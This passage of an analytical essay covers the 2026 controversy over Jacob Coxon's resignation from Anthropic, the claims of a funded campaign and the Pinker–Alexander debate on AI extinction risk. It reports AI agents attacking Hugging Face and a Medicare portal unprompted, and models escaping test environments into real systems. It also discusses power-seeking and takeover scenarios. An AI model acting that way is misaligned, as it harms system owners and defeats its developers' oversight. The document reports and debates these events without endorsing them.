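Hubinger and Leike had written their assessments mainly for other researchers. In September 2026, Hubinger repeated his worries about superintelligence to a much larger audience, in support of a colleague who had just resigned. Within days, politicians were calling for action and critics had described the episode as a publicity campaign.

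### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, in which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes his accusation that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a "marketing stunt".

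According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the competitive pressure they were under, but he did not accuse them of faking it. Researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He thought private companies should not decide alone whether to continue, and that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be needed.

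Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to solve it.

This is unusually direct support for the claim that technical work has lagged, because Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic. It does not show that he had become more alarmed, since his estimates from 2024 and 2025 already implied a 29–39% chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI, though they included outcomes other than extinction and had no time limit.

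*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September. Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI, which carried a similar warning, had reached about 6 million. X counts a view whenever a post appears on a screen, so many fewer people will have read Coxon's post carefully, but the difference is still very large. The blogger paddo attributes it to the colleagues who agreed in public. Besides Hubinger, two Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the time called for "extreme caution". The newsletter Obsolete instead points to earlier news, especially the discovery that OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being told to. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested either.

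Politicians reacted quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, although he had already been drafting one. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the posts "scary as hell". Andy Burnham told Britain's House of Commons that AI posed "risks to national security". The consumer group Public Citizen responded with *Concerns over AI Corporations’ Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch After Dire Warnings*, a statement that tied Coxon's warning to recent cases of AI systems getting into outside computers.

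Dario Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The day before, he had published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling on companies to coordinate a slower pace. He accepted Coxon's account of the danger but not a ban, writing that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Anthropic had also given reason for doubt by removing a pledge to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks, as the Straits Times reported in *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

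### The accusation of a funded campaign

Parker Thayer, a researcher, called Coxon's posts the start of "a VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats "regulate AI into oblivion". According to Ough (2026) in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, Thayer had found that people known for warning about extinction shared the posts in the first few minutes. Thayer wrote that these people and the AI companies belonged to overlapping funding networks. The funders included Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn partly finances. Moskovitz and Tallinn are both investors in Anthropic.

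Elon Musk replied that the groundwork for "this psy op" had been prepared for a long time and that Coxon's posts were "just the match that lit the fire". Musk had paid for most of the 2015 safety grants and signed the 2023 pause letter, but by then he owned a competing AI company. Within a week he joined Amodei and Sam Altman in calling for a slower pace.

Critics gave different accounts of the supposed operation's aim, and these are hard to reconcile. Thayer thought its organisers wanted to crush AI with regulation, which would cost Anthropic's investors a great deal of money. Others made the familiar charge that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to impress investors and shut out smaller rivals. But Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on more capable models, which would be unlikely to impress investors.

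There is good evidence that Coxon's announcement was planned. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story quoting him 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that discuss AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. As paddo points out, this looks like an ordinary press embargo, in which journalists receive a story early and agree when to publish it. People leaving a company with a message often arrange embargoes, which do not require a funder.

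A more serious allegation followed on 24 September, when the technology publication Pirate Wires said in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (2026) that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent people in AI safety, had been booking Coxon's interviews. Coxon had said that he was not working with any outside organisations. One source also said that the firm had booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that coincided with Coxon's announcement. The conservative site RedState covered the story the next day in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (Smith, 2026). Pirate Wires' announcement cites only unnamed sources. If they are right, Coxon misled people about who was helping him, which is a good reason to check his other statements about himself but has no bearing on what Hubinger believes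 or on whether Anthropic has a plan.

Coxon had less to gain financially than the critics implied. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports that he told Axios he had left Anthropic before his shares vested, so he would not profit if his warnings raised the company's value. But he was not a long-serving insider there. Accounts of his stay range from six weeks to four months, and he had never worked on alignment at either company.

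Ben Goertzel, who had criticised the Singularity Institute in 2010, made a subtler version of the charge in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He argues that Coxon belonged to an organised movement before joining either company, did not become alarmed because of what he saw there, and chose when to speak out with the movement's help. He also accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt. Goertzel's account is compatible with nearly everything known about the episode, but it is an accusation about how the warning reached the public, and Coxon could have had help publicising it and still been sincere.

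The safety side clearly engages in organised persuasion. In April The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an event in Berkeley where video creators learned how to warn their audiences about rogue AI. Groups worried about losing control of AI were recruiting these creators, who usually covered subjects such as romance novels and climate change.

### Alexander's reply

In October Alexander answered the claim that the warnings were a corporate plot with three arguments:

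1. Experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside them.
2. The leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had AI companies.
3. If there were a plot, it would be an extremely stupid one.

The second argument is the best documented. Amodei took part in a long discussion of AI risk with Yudkowsky and others in 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and he hoped to make them cooperate. That year he hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body. His 2026 call for companies to pace themselves closely resembles what he wanted in 2017. This is strong evidence that he is sincere, though the proposal could also benefit his company.

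To support the first argument, Alexander cites the 2024 survey of AI researchers and a list of individuals. Several of them had worked for the companies, including Christiano, Hinton and Daniel Kokotajlo, so they are better evidence about motives than about independence. Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander also mentions that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and is not worried. The list shows that people without a commercial interest give these warnings, but not how common such worry is among experts.

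These arguments count strongly against the corporate version of the accusation but hardly at all against Thayer's, because a movement can be sincere and independent of the companies and still be rich and well organised. The evidence against Thayer's version is that the worry was widespread before anyone could have staged it. In July, two months before Coxon resigned, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had endorsed a slower pace.

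### Who promoted the backlash

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group critical of AI companies, examined attacks on people who warn about AI. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts making these attacks. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR. All nine became much more common immediately after Coxon's resignation.

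Johnston concluded that an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the AI industry and the White House had produced and amplified much of this. They included the political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of the industry's political work. He acknowledged that well-funded groups were also trying hard to publicise AI risk, and that some of the most active critics had no known connection to the industry.

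Johnston's evidence has the same weakness as Thayer's, since both rely on timing and financial ties. A post with 170 million views will draw immediate responses from people who disagree with it, whether or not anyone organises them. Johnston also chose his accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so his sample can show who was vocal but not what share of all the criticism came from the industry.

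Evidence of payment would be stronger, and some appeared in November. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers who had probably received money to promote articles favourable to the AI industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most did not say that their posts were advertisements, but one did and named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But these campaigns had been running for over a year, so they do not show that anyone paid for the reaction to Coxon.

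An earlier finding by Johnston is much weaker than it sounds. According to Tom's Hardware, he linked Acutus, a news site that used AI to interview people under the names of invented journalists, to Leading the Future. Users had shared the site's articles on X only four times, and about half of those shares came from the president of a public relations firm. One of the firm's clients was a consultancy whose chief executive had co-founded Leading the Future. About two shares on X are a reason to investigate, but they do not establish who paid for the site.

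| Accusation | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Funders staged Coxon's warning | A newspaper had the story early, sympathetic accounts shared it quickly, and safety groups train people to spread such messages | That anyone paid for or directed his resignation |
| A PR firm ran his media appearances | He denied outside help | That the unnamed sources who contradict him are right |
| The warnings serve AI companies | Two major funders of AI safety are also investors in Anthropic | That they pay for warnings in order to increase the value of their shares |
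| The industry organised the backlash | Accounts with industry ties posted many of the attacks, and one paid post named an industry group | That these accounts coordinated, or that the backlash depended on them |

### Present harms and the industry's story

Lennard (2026), a critic on the left, argues in The Intercept article *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of extinction is convenient for the companies whether or not their executives are sincere. She finds the timing suspicious because Altman, Amodei and Musk called for a slowdown while opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. She also mentions that AI stocks fell during the week of warnings, which does not fit the idea that the warnings were good advertising but does not affect her main point.

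The Zurich experiments on distraction did not settle whether extinction warnings draw politicians' attention away from such problems. But Lennard's own examples make a distraction effect harder to prove, because people were organising successfully against data centres and classroom AI after several years of prominent extinction warnings.

In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) makes a related complaint from a different political direction. An OpenAI agent had breached a portal belonging to Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. Korman considers the breach an ordinary security failure and thinks AI companies handle such failures worse because they are preoccupied with a coming "machine god". He may be right about the companies' priorities, but an AI agent entering a system against its developers' wishes is both a security failure and a small loss of control,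 so the breach does not clearly favour either description.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball says he thinks journalists accepted the warnings too easily. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter answered, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball argues that the AI industry has imposed its own story about machines so brilliant they endanger everyone, and that reporters assume the people who build the technology know best. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, a co-author of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, complaining about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

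Ball's argument about expertise is strong. Someone can be very good at training language models and have no special ability to predict human extinction, as the inconsistent answers AI researchers gave in surveys illustrate. His account of where the story came from is weaker. MIRI's founders were warning about unfriendly AI years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and Ball himself mentions Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence. It would be more accurate to say that people who already believed the story helped found the companies. Ball also says the real answer to the warnings concerns their framing, not their probabilities. But a story can have a suspicious history and an unattractive framing and still describe a real danger, so critics eventually have to address the arguments themselves.

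### Pinker's arguments and Alexander's answers

Pinker had been addressing scenarios of AI catastrophe since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, which dismissed most of them. On 20 September 2026 Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, published in the magazine Quillette (Pinker, 2026). Alexander responded at length in October, and Pinker published a much longer essay in November. Pinker repeated four objections throughout the dispute.

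Pinker argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, so intelligence is not a single quantity. He argues that such a system also has to learn about the world through observation and experiment, which limits what it can know. He thinks people who fear superintelligence instead imagine a scale that runs from animals through dull and clever people to an all-knowing machine.

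In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that there is no good reason to expect progress to stop just below human ability. Alexander adds that abilities tend to rise together. People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others, researchers have found similar patterns in animals, and the AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets.

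Alexander has the better forecasting record here. In a 2022 debate, he predicted that larger models would overcome simple failures, such as being unable to add one trophy to two. Pinker doubted it, but GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker said he doubted that AI would improve exponentially, but METR's time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since. However, the models' weakness at designing evaluations fits Pinker's picture of uneven ability. Alexander's argument also does not settle how much a very intelligent machine could achieve without slow experiments in the physical world. Yudkowsky's story of a weapon built from proteins ordered by email depends on the answer.

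Pinker argues that intelligence does not bring a desire for power. He says that being able to reach goals is different from having any particular goal, and that people and other animals got their taste for dominance from evolution, which did not design AI. *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026) lists the link between intelligence and the desire for power among the main themes of a November interview with Pinker.

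Most alignment researchers agree with the premise, but they worry that a machine might seek power without wanting it for its own sake. A system with almost any long-term goal could achieve more of it with more money and computing power, and none of it if people switched it off. This argument is strongest for AI systems that pursue goals over long periods, and training such systems is also what worried Hubinger most. It applies much less to a chatbot that answers one question at a time.

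In 2018 Pinker argued that AI takeover scenarios require brilliant people and machines to make idiotic mistakes. He found it absurd that engineers clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would give it control of the world without testing it, or that the AI would be clever enough to take over but too stupid to understand what its makers had meant. His favourite target is a machine told to make paperclips that uses human bodies as raw material, and he still calls most such scenarios "preposterous".

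The part about misunderstanding is a good objection to the paperclip story as people often tell it. It does not apply to an AI that understands its instructions but has acquired a different goal in training, which is what Alexander and most alignment researchers now fear. Events have also weakened the part about testing. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that tests had themselves caused trouble, because models had broken out of the test environments and reached real computer systems.

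Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between 20% and 33%. Pinker calls such numbers "moods with decimal points", according to Robbins (2026). *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins's satirical scorecard, also gives Alexander a point for defending the attempt to calculate. Pinker is right that these figures are not measurements, and people should not treat the difference between 20% and 33% as meaningful. But nobody can decide how much to spend on preventing a disaster without some idea of how likely it is. Someone who refuses to give a number still has to act as if the chance were negligible, large or somewhere in between.

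Pinker's November essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), opens with a passage from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped to write, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker observes that 2027, the year the scenario gave as most likely, was only six weeks away. This is slightly unfair, because the passage sets the killing in mid-2030. The 2027 date was for the arrival of extremely capable AI.

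Robbins notices that the two men agree more than their tone suggests. Both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it, and neither wants to ban it.

### How each man thinks the other behaves

Alexander objected to Pinker's lack of respect as much as to his arguments. He accused Pinker of calling people who worry about AI paranoid, and of saying or promoting claims that they were afraid because they were male or untrustworthy because of their unconventional lifestyles. He called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable" and admitted that he had proposed the debate to watch Pinker squirm, not because debates find the truth.

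Pinker apologised for any unintended offence, praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, and said he was puzzled by the accusation. He wrote that he had criticised ideas and that Alexander was taking it personally. He also rejected the debate format because it rewards clever insults and lets an audience vote on a complicated question.

Pinker's distinction between people and ideas is sound, and calling a scenario preposterous is acceptable because it criticizes an idea. Remarks about someone's sex or lifestyle are not acceptable, even when the writer is only repeating them. Alexander's letter is ruder than Pinker's, but it also quotes an opposing argument and answers it in detail, so the letters' manners alone are little guide to which of the two was right.

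Alexander also attributes Pinker's disagreement to stubbornness, much as the Singularity Institute's supporters once blamed their critics, but he cites a list of Pinker's failed predictions as justification.

### Cheerful warnings and careful ones

Some people do not believe that the researchers mean what they say. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (wennerberg, 2026) compares two statements. Hubinger announced a greater than 10% chance of human extinction with an exclamation mark, as if it were a fun fact. In November, in the middle of a long, heavily qualified post, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote that there was perhaps a 20% chance that misaligned AI would prevent people from living normally within a year, because they were dead, enslaved or caught up in the resulting chaos. People expect anyone who believes such things to be terrified, so both the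 cheerfulness and the qualifications make the belief seem insincere.

Nobody doubts the sincerity of protesters who chain themselves to OpenAI's gates, but wennerberg thinks they can seem slightly mad. Researchers may therefore have no tone that makes them seem both sincere and reliable. wennerberg's essay offers no data, and Hubinger's post is a doubtful example of failure, since paddo credits it with helping to make Coxon's warning widely known. A statement can impress people because of who makes it, even if the wording is odd.

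The two numbers are also further apart than they look. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean an annual risk of

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1%.

Shlegeris's figure for a single year is about 20 times as high. Much of the gap could arise because he included outcomes short of extinction, while Hubinger gave only a minimum and may expect most of the danger to come later. But a newspaper reader who sees "10%" and "20%" is unlikely to realize that the two statements differ so much.

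### What governments and the public said

The US administration sided with the backlash. In September President Donald Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX", and Johnston reports that the White House shared a Pentagon account's post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

Many in Congress were more alarmed, and dozens of members called for action after Coxon's resignation. Ough noted that most of them were Democrats, which Thayer found suspiciously convenient. But Cruz's reaction shows that the alarm was not confined to one party.

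Some officials abroad also took the danger more seriously than Trump did. Fortune reports that in the week Coxon resigned, the United Nations human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries to establish "cast-iron guarantees" of AI safety "before it is too late". Burnham's phrase about national security was much milder than Hubinger's talk of AI killing all humans.

American polling suggests that the public noticed the dispute. According to Johnston, data from Blue Rose Research suggested that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week of September than in the whole previous year. The poll measured how important people considered AI, not whether they agreed with the warnings. People may have begun to care more because they believed Coxon, worried about their jobs, or thought the warnings were a hoax.
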